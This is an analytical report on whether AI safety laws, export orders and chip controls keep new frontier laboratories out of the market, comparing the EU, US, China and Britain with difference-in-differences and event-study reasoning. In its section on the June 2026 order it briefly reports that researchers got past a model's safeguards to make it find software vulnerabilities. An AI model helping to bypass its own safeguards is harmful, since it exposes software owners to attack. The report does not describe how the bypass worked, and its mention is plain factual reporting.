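Safe Superintelligence had capital and talent, though it lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta in 2025. It has released nothing in about 30 months. In July 2026 Nvidia took a stake in the company, and Safe Superintelligence expects the deal to increase its computing tenfold within a year (Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*), so it was probably short of chips. Regulation is a poor explanation for the lack of a release, because a laboratory with no revenue and no model on the market has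 few obligations under California's or Europe's rules. But the lack of a product is weak evidence of any barrier, because the company never planned to sell anything soon and may have a strong model that outsiders have not seen.

Xiaomi's AI lab had a large parent company, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, to fund it. The lab released its first MiMo model in April 2025, and a year later MiMo-V2.5-Pro tied for the best open-weight model on version 4.0. It did not have to persuade outside investors that it would survive until its first sale, which suggests that long-term funding can make up for a late start. But the lab works under Chinese law and American limits on chip exports, so we cannot infer from its success what an American startup with the same backing would have done.

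The strongest evidence for a regulatory explanation would be a new laboratory that had ample money, chips and a proven team, and stalled only after the laws applied. There is no such case on record so far. This is only weak evidence against a large regulatory effect, because few new laboratories have had all three.

### Effects that come late or early

A laboratory takes years to get from founding to a frontier model, so if regulation affected founding in 2026, the leaderboards would not show it until much later. Reflection took more than two and a half years from its founding to release its first model. At that pace, a laboratory founded on the day SB 53 took effect would release nothing until the second half of 2028. Matching the leaders could take longer still. FutureSearch's median forecast has Reflection reaching the top five in October 2031, with a one-in-ten chance by June 2028, and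 Ineffable reaching it in 2036. Given these forecasts, a lack of new frontier laboratories in 2027 would not be surprising.

Most of the companies people now cite for or against the laws made their basic decisions before any duty applied. By then, their founders had quit their jobs and taken investors' money. The laws could still slow or discourage them, but making them give up would take a larger shock than stopping someone from starting.

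A law can change behaviour before it takes effect, which distorts before-and-after comparisons. European legislators began adding duties for general-purpose models in 2023, and SB 1047 was before California's legislature for much of 2024. If founders were already holding back by then, entry in the "before" period was already reduced, and the comparison will understate the effect of regulation. Anticipation can also bring releases forward. Europe gave models already on the market two extra years to comply, so developers with nearly finished models had a reason to release them before the duties applied. A burst of releases before that date and a lull after it would then look like a fall in entry.

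Safe Superintelligence's first funding round offers a rough test of whether the prospect of regulation deterred investors. Its founders announced the company in June 2024, while California was debating SB 1047. They announced a $1 billion round on 4 September, a week after the legislature passed the bill and more than three weeks before the veto. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) lists Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned loudly against the bill, among the investors. The firm's partners evidently thought the company worth backing at a $5 billion valuation while a bill they considered harmful awaited the governor's signature. They may have expected the veto, or expected Safe Superintelligence to release nothing for years, so the case cannot show how much the threat of regulation lowered the price.

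An effect will probably appear in funding data sooner than in model scores, because investors can change their offers within weeks of a vote. A useful test would compare laboratories planning training runs above 10^26 FLOP with similar AI companies planning smaller ones, before and after each unexpected development in the legislature. But few startups publish their training plans, and the press often reports private valuations months late, if at all.

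## What can differences between jurisdictions show?

Laboratories in Europe and the United States buy the same chips and compete for the same researchers, but they have faced different laws at different times. Comparing the two places might therefore separate the effect of the laws from the effect of the cost of chips and researchers.

### Difference-in-differences

Economists usually make such comparisons with a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change in entry where a rule applies and subtract the change over the same period where it does not:

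Effect = (EU after − EU before) − (US after − US before)

The subtraction removes lasting differences between the places, such as the size of their economies, and changes that affect both equally, such as a worldwide rise in chip prices. The remaining difference is the effect of the rule, provided that both places would otherwise have moved in parallel. Researchers can only check whether they moved in parallel before the rule, and finding that they did supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

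Suppose, with invented numbers, that the EU adopts a safety law and the US does not.

| | Laboratories before | Laboratories after | Change | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 | 3 | +1 | 50% |
| US | 6 | 12 | +6 | 100% |

The EU went from two laboratories to three, while the US went from six to twelve. An absolute comparison assumes that the EU would otherwise have added six laboratories, as the US did, so the law seems to have reduced the EU count by five. A proportional comparison assumes that the EU count would otherwise have doubled to four, so the law seems to have reduced it by one, or 25%. These assumptions can't both be right, because the EU and the US started with different numbers of laboratories.

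The law may also have had no effect. Suppose American investors became excited about AI and mostly funded founders they could meet in person. If the US would have gone from six laboratories to nine without that boom, its growth would have matched Europe's 50%, and the boom would account for the whole 25% gap. Luck could also account for it, since the numbers are so small that one more European success would have closed the gap.

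### Europe was already behind

US Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in early 2025 that the EU was "late to the race" in AI because of its digital rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). The AI Act cannot have caused most of that delay. *The AI Act Should Be Technology Neutral* (2023), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that criticised the draft Act, described the EU as already falling behind in AI research, investment and adoption. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began two and a half years later.

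Europe's older digital rules could still be responsible. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that they are not. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, attributes Europe's lag mainly to four other causes:

- a fragmented market, in which a company that succeeds in one member state cannot easily expand to the rest
- thin capital markets, which leave growing companies short of money
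- harsh bankruptcy laws, which discourage founders from taking risks
- migration policy that does little to attract foreign talent

Bradford's best evidence is about timing. Europe regulated the digital economy lightly before 2010, and its e-Commerce Directive of 2000 protected online platforms much as American law did. Yet Google (1998) and Facebook (2004) had no European equivalents. European digital rules since 2010 have mostly affected large American companies, which have continued to innovate.

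Critics can answer both points. Europe had a data protection law from 1995, and Bradford quotes the legal scholar Tal Zarsky as saying that if it had applied everywhere, "we might not have had Facebook, Gmail, or Amazon". American companies also grew large at home before they had to comply with Europe's rules, while European startups had to comply from the beginning. Bradford accepts that the EU's 2018 privacy law, the GDPR, imposed real costs on small companies, and that the four causes are hard to weigh against each other. Bradford's argument shows that Europe could have fallen behind without strict digital rules, but not that the rules had no effect.

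Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, supported the critics in a 2024 report for the European Commission. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which defends the AI Act, acknowledges the report's warning that excessive regulation may hold back Europe's digital competitiveness. Draghi also blamed fragmented markets and scarce capital, so he and Bradford agree that other factors matter but disagree about how much regulation does.

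Difference-in-differences removes the effect of a lasting difference between jurisdictions only if that effect stays constant. Bradford's four causes are older than the AI Act, but their effects can grow. *GDPR and Home Bias* counts 137 American venture capital funds larger than $1 billion since 2013 and only 11 in the EU. That gap mattered less to AI developers when a leading model cost $10 million. As training costs rise, more of the necessary funding rounds are too large for most European investors, and entry in Europe falls further behind even if no law changes. Entry in the two places would then not have followed parallel trends even without the AI Act, and the method would wrongly attribute the effect of expensive chips to the Act.

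Regulation causes some of the capital shortage. Mano, Musso and colleagues (2026), in a discussion note for the International Monetary Fund, describe policy barriers that limit bank lending across European borders and the scale of venture capital. If these barriers prevented a founder from raising a billion euros, laws other than safety laws were partly responsible for keeping that founder out.

### Mistral

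Mistral, based in Paris, is Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models, and both sides can use it as an example. In July 2025, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed an open letter asking the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. The same month, Mistral signed the Code of Practice. A company has good reason to ask for fewer duties whether or not they threaten it, so Mistral's funding is better evidence of how regulation affects it than the letter is.

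In September 2026, thirteen months after the European duties began, Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round ever by a European technology company. The valuation is close to the $25 billion reported in March for Reflection, an American newcomer. Investors evidently did not think the Act would ruin a company that depends on European customers. But Mistral is older than Reflection and already serves more than 125 large companies, so one might have expected a higher valuation.

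Samsung led Mistral's funding round, and *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led it. The Commission, which enforces the AI Act, was therefore helping to finance a company subject to it. If European funding held up after 2025, public money might have hidden a loss of other funding caused by the Act.

Mistral also sells "sovereign" AI, which lets customers keep control of their data and depend less on foreign suppliers. In its announcement, Mistral lists data governance requirements among the things its customers consider. European rules may therefore bring Mistral some of its business while raising its costs. Distrust of American suppliers would bring it business even without the rules.

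### What studies of the Act have measured

No study yet seems to have measured how the AI Act affected the founding or funding of frontier laboratories, and the closest ones measure something else.

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, is an event study, which looks for unusual share price movements around an announcement. When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring for AI jobs earned higher returns. The effect was stronger for companies with compliance experience, and company size, lobbying and foreign exposure did not explain it. The paper concludes that investors valued familiarity with European regulation.

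That fits part of the entrenchment claim, because a newcomer has no such familiarity. But the 2021 draft had no duties for general-purpose models, and the study covers only publicly traded companies. The result shows that investors expected some established companies to gain from the Act, but not that any startup gave up.

In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) looked at whether approvals of medical devices that use AI, patent filings and venture funding for AI healthcare companies changed after the Act was announced. They found no sustained, statistically significant change in six years of data, although the averages for EU and other countries differed in one OECD dataset. That difference may only reflect how the countries differed before the announcement. Medical devices were already heavily regulated, so the Act may have added less to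 their makers' costs than it would to a frontier developer's.

A study of venture funding would have to allow for a few enormous deals. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) finds that IT infrastructure took 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but that a single combination of investor and country accounted for most of this. In the EU's 27 member states alone, the share was 28%. Very large deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. A researcher who measured European AI investment in euros could reverse a finding by including or leaving out Mistral's round.

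Research on the GDPR shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. In a chart in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), American investors' monthly deals with American ventures rise from 200 in 2014 to about 350 after the GDPR took effect, while their deals with European ventures fall from about 80 to 50. If the European figure had grown at the American rate, it would have reached 140, so a simple proportional comparison gives a fall of 64%, much of which comes from the rise in deals with American ventures.

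The underlying paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, also compares industries that depend heavily on data with those that depend on it less within each region, and then compares the European gap with the American one. This triple-difference design removes the effect of a boom that lifts all American industries equally. For the data-dependent European industries, it estimates a relative fall of 19.2% in rounds that had American investors but no EU ones. That is much smaller than 64%, although the outcomes are not identical.

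The same design could compare frontier developers with smaller AI companies in both regions. But the American boom favoured frontier developers in particular, so the extra comparison would not remove the boom's effect.

### China

China is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that binding rules stop new developers. Since August 2023, two years before Europe's duties for general-purpose models began, it has required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to meet rules on content and, in most cases, to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Chinese organisations still released 79 of the 164 frontier models that Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counts worldwide for 2025 using Epoch AI's data. American organisations released 68.

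These numbers show that compulsory registration is not enough to prevent entry. They don't rule out that registration reduced entry, because China might have had more entrants without it. The whole sample grew from 30 models in 2022 to 164 in 2025, so a before-and-after count would make almost any 2023 law look successful.

China also differs from Europe in ways that could outweigh the effect of its rules. The leading American chatbots are not officially available there, so Chinese laboratories have a large home market with fewer rivals. Some, such as Xiaomi's, have rich parent companies. American chip export controls work against them, and DeepSeek's founder has named those controls as his company's main problem. China's rules may also be mild. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act*, written in early 2024, describes the country's approach as light-touch and business-friendly, and as a signal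 meant to speed up technological progress. If so, China is evidence about mild rules combined with strong state support for the industry, and strict rules without that support could do more harm.

Whether China looks like a success also depends on what one counts.

| Outcome | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025 (Akimitsu) | 79 of 164 | 68 of 164 |
| Use on the platform OpenRouter, July 2026 (Akimitsu) | About 66% | 33% |
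| Best score on the Artificial Analysis index, version 4.3, October 2026 | 46, for the best model with published weights | 58 |

Release counts, OpenRouter usage and model scores do not directly measure the number of new organisations. A release count gives a leading model the same weight as a mediocre one, and it counts a company ten times if the company publishes ten versions. Usage on OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models, is skewed towards cheap models and excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Scores measure whether a laboratory has matched the leaders, which is the last stage of entry and one where China is still behind.

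Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all market shares in per cent. A market with one seller has an index of 10,000, and US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. In 2025 the index for developers of frontier models, based on their shares of releases, was only about 490, as it would be if 20 developers each released the same number of models. The same kind of data grouped by country gave an index of 2,977 in 2023 and 5,539 in 2026.

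Both results can be true at once. Suppose two countries have ten developers each, and all 20 developers release the same number of models. Each developer has 5% of the total, so the index for developers is 20 × 5² = 500. Each country has 50%, so the index for countries is 2 × 50² = 5,000. A defender of safety rules could cite the low figure as a sign that the industry is open, while a critic could cite the high one as a sign that Europe has been shut out.

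The 2026 figure is provisional because it covers only the 23 models released by July. In 2025, the last full year, the American and Chinese shares alone would give about 4,040. That is still high concentration, but it isn't clear evidence that the AI Act is the cause. The remaining countries, which released 17 models in total, include both EU members and countries with no binding law on frontier developers.

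The developer index measures something closer to entry, but it can also mislead. If the same 20 organisations released all the models every year, the index would stay near 500 even though no newcomer had entered. To detect entrenchment, a researcher would have to count the new developers.

### Britain

Britain seems a better comparison for the EU than the US or China. It has no binding law for frontier developers, and its economy is more like France's and Germany's than America's. If the AI Act were the main obstacle in Europe, we would expect new laboratories to do clearly better in Britain. Ineffable in London and AMI Labs in Paris raised similar amounts in spring 2026. Two companies are weak evidence, but the similar amounts don't suggest that investors demanded a large discount to invest in the EU.

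British founders have some advantages that don't depend on the law, and these confound the comparison. Bradford notes that 14 of the world's 100 most valuable private startups were European in January 2024 and that six of those were British, so Britain was doing unusually well for its size before the Act's duties applied. Google DeepMind has also trained researchers in London for more than a decade.

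Bosio, Butticè and colleagues found in *How Brexit reshaped venture capitals market* that Britain's main venture capital centres reduced their investments in the EU immediately after the Brexit announcement. A researcher comparing British and European funding over the past decade would therefore have to separate the effects of leaving the EU from those of avoiding its AI Act. British laboratories must still follow the Act when they sell models in the EU.

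### Laws that follow the customer

The biggest difficulty with all these comparisons is that the laws apply according to where a developer offers a model, not where it built it. A San Francisco laboratory that sells to German companies has the same European duties as one in Paris. The California and New York laws have a similar reach, so a developer that moves to Texas but keeps its customers in those states is still subject to their laws. For the same reason, the US was not an untreated comparison group even in the five months between the start of the European duties and the start of SB 53.

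People often call this the Brussels effect, a term Bradford coined for the way European rules spread abroad. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes it from the Act's direct legal reach over foreign companies. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) separates a de facto form, in which companies choose to offer their EU-compliant product in other countries too, from a de jure form, in which other governments copy the EU's law.

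Siegmann and Anderljung expect companies to sell one version everywhere when the European market is too large to abandon, the rules are strict, customers will tolerate the cost, and separate versions are expensive. Separate versions are especially expensive if a developer has to split them early, which they call "early forking", because a frontier developer could have to pay for another training run. Switching off a feature or adding a label for European users after training is much cheaper. Duties that affect how a developer trains or secures a model are therefore more likely to spread beyond Europe than duties about what users see.

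Some evidence suggests that the Act has influence abroad. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that cited the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, most often in the US. However, a company can cite the Act without changing its products because of it. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, also suggests that the Act may become one approach among several instead of the global standard.

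Spillovers of this kind make difference-in-differences understate the effect of a rule. Suppose the Act prevents 20% of would-be entrants from entering in Europe and, because American founders also want European customers, 15% in the US. Comparing the remaining 80% with the remaining 85% gives an estimated loss of about 6% instead of 20%. If founders in both places were equally exposed to the Act, the estimate would be zero, however large the true effect was.

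The error can also go the other way. *AI regulation* describes a three-step game in which a company can avoid a strict rule by using gaps between jurisdictions instead of adapting its product. If a French founder responds to the Act by starting a company in California, Europe has one fewer laboratory and the US has one more, so the absolute difference between them grows by two while the world total stays the same. A founder would move for this reason only if they expected to do without European customers or misunderstood whom the Act covers.

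A comparison of Europe with the US can still measure the extra burden of depending on European customers. An American newcomer can sell at home first and enter Europe once it is larger, while Mistral can't easily put off selling in Europe. It would therefore be better to compare developers by the share of their sales they expect to make in Europe than by where they are headquartered.

### Products withheld from Europe

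A developer that keeps a model out of Europe is usually already a frontier developer. Meta, for example, was already established when it declined to release an advanced model in the EU. Europeans did not get access to that model, but the number of frontier developers stayed the same.

A new laboratory can avoid nearly all of the AI Act's duties by not selling in Europe, so the Act should cost it no more than the profit it would have made from European customers. That profit may be a small part of the value of an American startup with no foreign sales, but most of the value of a European one. If American companies withhold their products from Europe, European newcomers might even benefit, because customers there would have fewer alternatives.

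Losing access to an AI product can still hurt the companies that use it. When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, Bertomeu and colleagues compared Italian companies with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* reports that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban. This figure measures the effect on companies that use AI, so it can't show whether a new laboratory would have started in Italy without the ban.

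Companies can also comply by offering a weaker product. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to meet requirements, while 60% had not. Their answers are relevant to the burden of AI regulation in general, but most such companies build applications, and few would have tried to train a frontier model.

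A late or missing release in Europe can have causes other than the AI Act. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) points to privacy law. American policy can also be a cause. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the first release of a new model to the US in June 2026. At the time, Washington was restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's strongest models. A researcher who looked only at how many weeks Europeans waited would have wrongly attributed this delay to EU regulation.

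## What do sudden government orders and chip export controls reveal?

On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Chip prices and AI researchers' pay barely change in the days around such an order, so a study of it can separate the effect of regulation from the effects of those costs, which a comparison of Europe with the United States cannot do.

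### How an event study works

An event study starts with a dated surprise. Researchers use the period before it to predict what would have happened otherwise, then measure the gap between the prediction and the outcome. For a share price, the usual prediction is based on the market as a whole:

Abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

The values of a and b come from the weeks or months before the event. Suppose a share had no trend of its own (a = 0) and usually moved 1.2% for every 1% move in the market (b = 1.2). If the market falls 1% on the day of the event, the share's predicted return is −1.2%. If the share rises 2% that day, its abnormal return is 3.2%.

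The main confounder, rising training costs, changes little over a short period. If the cost of the largest training runs grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, as Cottier and colleagues estimated, it grows only about 4% in 18 days. But other news may arrive in the same few days, and prices react only to the part of the news that investors had not expected. Entry takes years, so the study must use a faster-reacting stand-in for it, such as customers' choices or a company's valuation.

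### The order of 12 June 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| 12 June | The order arrives, and Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| 26 June | The government clears Mythos 5 for some US organisations; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | The government lifts the order |
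| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for all users |

The two names refer to the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past those safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. A government official, however, blamed the company's "recklessness", Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

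The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone within hours, though its older models stayed available.

The order's legal basis was an export rule. 赵, in *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大”*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commerce Secretary cited a risk of use by foreign military intelligence and required a licence before any foreigner could access the model. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call it the first US export control on an AI model rather than on chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that without a comprehensive federal AI law, the government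 can act only by improvising with other powers in this way. The order therefore had a safety motive, but it set no general duty that other developers could plan for in advance.

### Where Fable 5's users went

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. Anthropic's coding tool can record which model helped to write a proposed change to a program. Among the changes credited to Claude, 82.3% listed Fable 5 before the order and 0.9% during it. Most of the users switched to an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, which was listed on 74.6% of the changes during the order. After access returned, Fable 5's share recovered to only 26.9%.

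The weak recovery has more ordinary explanations than lasting damage from the order. Hua selected programmers who had tried Fable 5 in its launch days, when their use was probably at its highest. Until 7 July, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on the model, and after that date they had to pay extra for it. Another third of the changes after the order credited Claude without naming a model, mostly because of one programmer's custom note.

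The records contain little information about moves to rival companies, because a programmer who left would stop crediting Claude. However, Claude was credited in 16.5% of all the changes these programmers proposed in the launch days, 6.7% during the order and 8.1% afterwards. The share was also 6.7% before Fable 5 came out, so the order seems to have ended a launch surge without driving many established users away.

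Losing the better model also made little measurable difference to their work. With access to Fable 5, the share of changes accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). That fits Goldstein and Salib's argument that customers can manage with a model slightly behind the best. But acceptance is a crude measure of quality, because the programmers themselves approved 95% of a sample of these changes.

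A second source, the blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), tracked several companies' shares of weekly traffic on OpenRouter. The table leaves out the third week of June.

| Company or model family | Before Fable 5 (2–8 June) | Launch and order (9–15 June) | Late in the suspension (23–29 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| GLM (Z.ai) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
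| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| Total traffic, trillions of tokens | 24 | 29 | 32 |

The post concludes that Anthropic lost 3.1 points of share, mainly to GLM, a family of models from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It measures the fall from the week of Fable 5's launch, which was unusually good for Anthropic. Measured from the week before the launch, the loss was 1.5 points. Google lost 3.2 points and DeepSeek lost 6.8, although the order applied to neither. Because total traffic grew by a third, Anthropic's traffic still rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens a week to 5.6 trillion.

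GLM's gain is real but probably smaller than the table suggests. The same post puts an older GLM model at about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, which would be nearly 2% of all traffic rather than zero. Z.ai also released a new model, GLM-5.2, within days of the order, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. By the end of the month, GLM-5.2 led the rankings of models with published weights (James, 2026, *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*), so its quality and low price would have won customers even without the order.

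The share price of Z.ai, which trades in Hong Kong as Zhipu, also cannot show how much investors thought the order was worth to a competitor, because too much other news came out the same weekend. The order arrived after Friday's trading in Hong Kong had ended. On Monday 15 June the price touched HK$1,620, up 47.68% from the previous close, according to Caixin's *智谱盘中一度涨近48% 新模型GLM-5.2已全量开放* (2026). Ordinary market movement would not predict a rise that large, but Caixin also points to the full release of GLM-5.2 and the approaching end of a period in which early shareholders could not sell. *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026) links the jump to the open release and to customers leaving American companies because of rising prices.

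### What 18 days cannot show

Nobody can found a laboratory and train a frontier model in 18 days. Graylin and Rosenwasser nevertheless describe three releases during that period as responses to the order: a model from Rio de Janeiro's city government, one from the Japanese laboratory Sakana, and GLM-5.2. A developer can bring forward an announcement or rewrite its advertising in a few days, but it must already have done most of the technical work. Rio's model was also an adaptation of one by the Chinese company Alibaba. At most, the order gave existing developers a better time to look for customers.

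The order restricted an incumbent, so it is an odd test of whether rules protect incumbents. A rule that takes the leading product off the market gives every competitor a chance to win its users. The evidence from June suggests that this chance was small, because most of the visible users moved to another model from the same company.

That fallback may be the episode's most important lesson about entry, because a startup with one model has nothing else to sell. If the hypothetical entrant that spends $1.03 billion evenly over two years lost its only product for 18 days, it would spend about $25 million in that time, without knowing at the start whether the order would last days or months. Anthropic also had the staff to train a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and it had already been working closely with the government for weeks. A newcomer might have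 neither advantage, though it would be less likely to receive such an order if its model were weaker.

A longer order could also have raised the talent barrier. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. The order would affect a smaller share, since many foreign-born researchers are US citizens, but a laboratory that has to keep some of its staff away from its best model will struggle to improve it. That effect would appear in hiring data, where a researcher might mistake it for a shortage of talent.

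OpenAI is a poor comparison group for these weeks. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI said it was limiting the release at the government's request and did not want this process to become the long-term default. On the same day, the government cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). OpenAI's share on OpenRouter had already reached 4.3% in the week of 16–22 June, so nearly all of its growth came before customers could try GPT-5.6.

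A request carries no penalty, so it isn't binding. But OpenAI had good reason to agree, because it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's product. A researcher who counted only statutes would miss this kind of pressure. Such pressure might matter more to investors than SB 53 does, because they can read SB 53 before they invest.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 allows an event study of actual safety legislation. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The law firm Linklaters describes weeks of uncertainty before his 30 September deadline to decide. Investors therefore knew roughly when the decision would come, so only the outcome could surprise them.

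The size of the surprise depends on what they expected. Let p be the probability that investors gave to the bill becoming law, and D the amount by which a company is worth more without the law. Just before the decision, the share price already includes a discount of p × D. The decision then moves it as follows:

Change after a veto = p × D

Change after a signature = −(1 − p) × D

If a developer's value rose 2% on the veto and investors had thought a signature 40% likely, the full effect of the law would have been 2% ÷ 0.4 = 5%. If they had thought it only 10% likely, the effect would have been 20%. A study therefore needs a separate estimate of that probability, perhaps from a betting market.

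The veto of SB 1047 should have raised the value of established developers if the bill mainly threatened to burden them. If it mainly promised to protect them from newcomers, the veto should have lowered their value and made potential entrants more valuable. The bill could have had both effects, in which case an incumbent's price would show only the net effect. Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* reports that Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill and that Elon Musk, who owned the newcomer xAI, supported it. If the bill would have protected incumbents, Meta and OpenAI, two of the largest, were opposing their own interests.

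Share prices are hard to use here because almost none of the relevant companies were publicly traded in September 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private. Alphabet and Meta were public, but frontier AI was a small part of their value. If a share's unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 1.5%, a one-day change must be about 3% to stand out from chance. A law that cost a $2 trillion company $1 billion would lower its share price by 0.05%, about a sixtieth of the change needed.

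For newcomers, a researcher would have to use prices from funding rounds. Startups raise money perhaps once a year, so hardly any would have agreed a price both in the week before the veto and in the week after. Safe Superintelligence announced a $1 billion round while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, but that round has no matching price from after the veto. A better sample would cover many startups over several months, but the cost of training also changes over that time.

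The veto also left room for another law. Crowell & Moring quote Newsom as saying that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", and he signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Investors who foresaw that would have raised their valuations by less than the full cost of SB 1047. Linklaters adds that 17 other AI bills became law in the same session, so a study of how valuations responded to the veto would also have to remove the effect of that news.

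No event study of the veto seems to exist. The nearest work is *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), which builds daily measures of news about four kinds of AI risk. It estimates how strongly each American share responds to that news, then tests whether the more sensitive shares earn different returns on average. Some peaks in coverage come from the EU AI Act, executive orders and state legislation. The method could show that investors care about AI policy in general, but it cannot isolate the effect of one bill, and it excludes unlisted startups. Anthropic's shares have traded since November 2026, so the next legislative surprise could at least be used to test the effect on one incumbent directly.

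### Chip export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the aim as slowing China's progress. The controls apply to the companies that sell chips and require nothing of the developers who train models, but they make computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers.

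Chinese laboratories got around the controls by renting chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a developer with money but not enough chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the embargo on advanced chips was. An American startup that is short of chips usually lacks money or a supplier willing to sign a long contract, whereas DeepSeek's shortage came partly from US export controls. However, Liang had a hedge fund to pay for the work, and other Chinese developers may have less funding. Brookings, a US think tank, lists limited access to large-scale computing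 and to capital as constraints on China's AI industry.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls failed, because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. They note that Chinese models with published weights went from less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. But the controls could still have had an effect, since the gap might have narrowed faster or closed completely without them. Their evidence does show that the controls didn't stop Chinese laboratories from training strong models.

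Test results for Kimi K3, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released in July 2026, are consistent with chip export controls having a partial effect. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. In another test, of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best closed models did so on about 20. Moonshot had trained a very large model but had not matched the leaders, at least at hacking, and limited access to chips may be only one of the reasons.

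The date of a control is also a poor guide to when it starts to constrain a developer, because chips already in a data centre keep working for years. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to weak enforcement, a growing grey market and algorithms that need less computing. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, relays the complaint that in June Canadians could not use Fable 5 while loopholes still let chips reach China. An event study of the days around a new control might find an effect on chip sellers' share prices, but it would be far too early to find one on Chinese models.

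China's own policy adds to the shortage. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, after Washington allowed limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, even though it outperformed the domestic chips available to them. Beijing wanted to create demand for Chinese chips. Attributing all of a laboratory's missing computing power to American law would therefore overstate that law's effect. The two countries' policies could eventually lower the barrier for Chinese developers if they produce a domestic supplier. James reports that GLM-5.2 runs on chips from China's Huawei.

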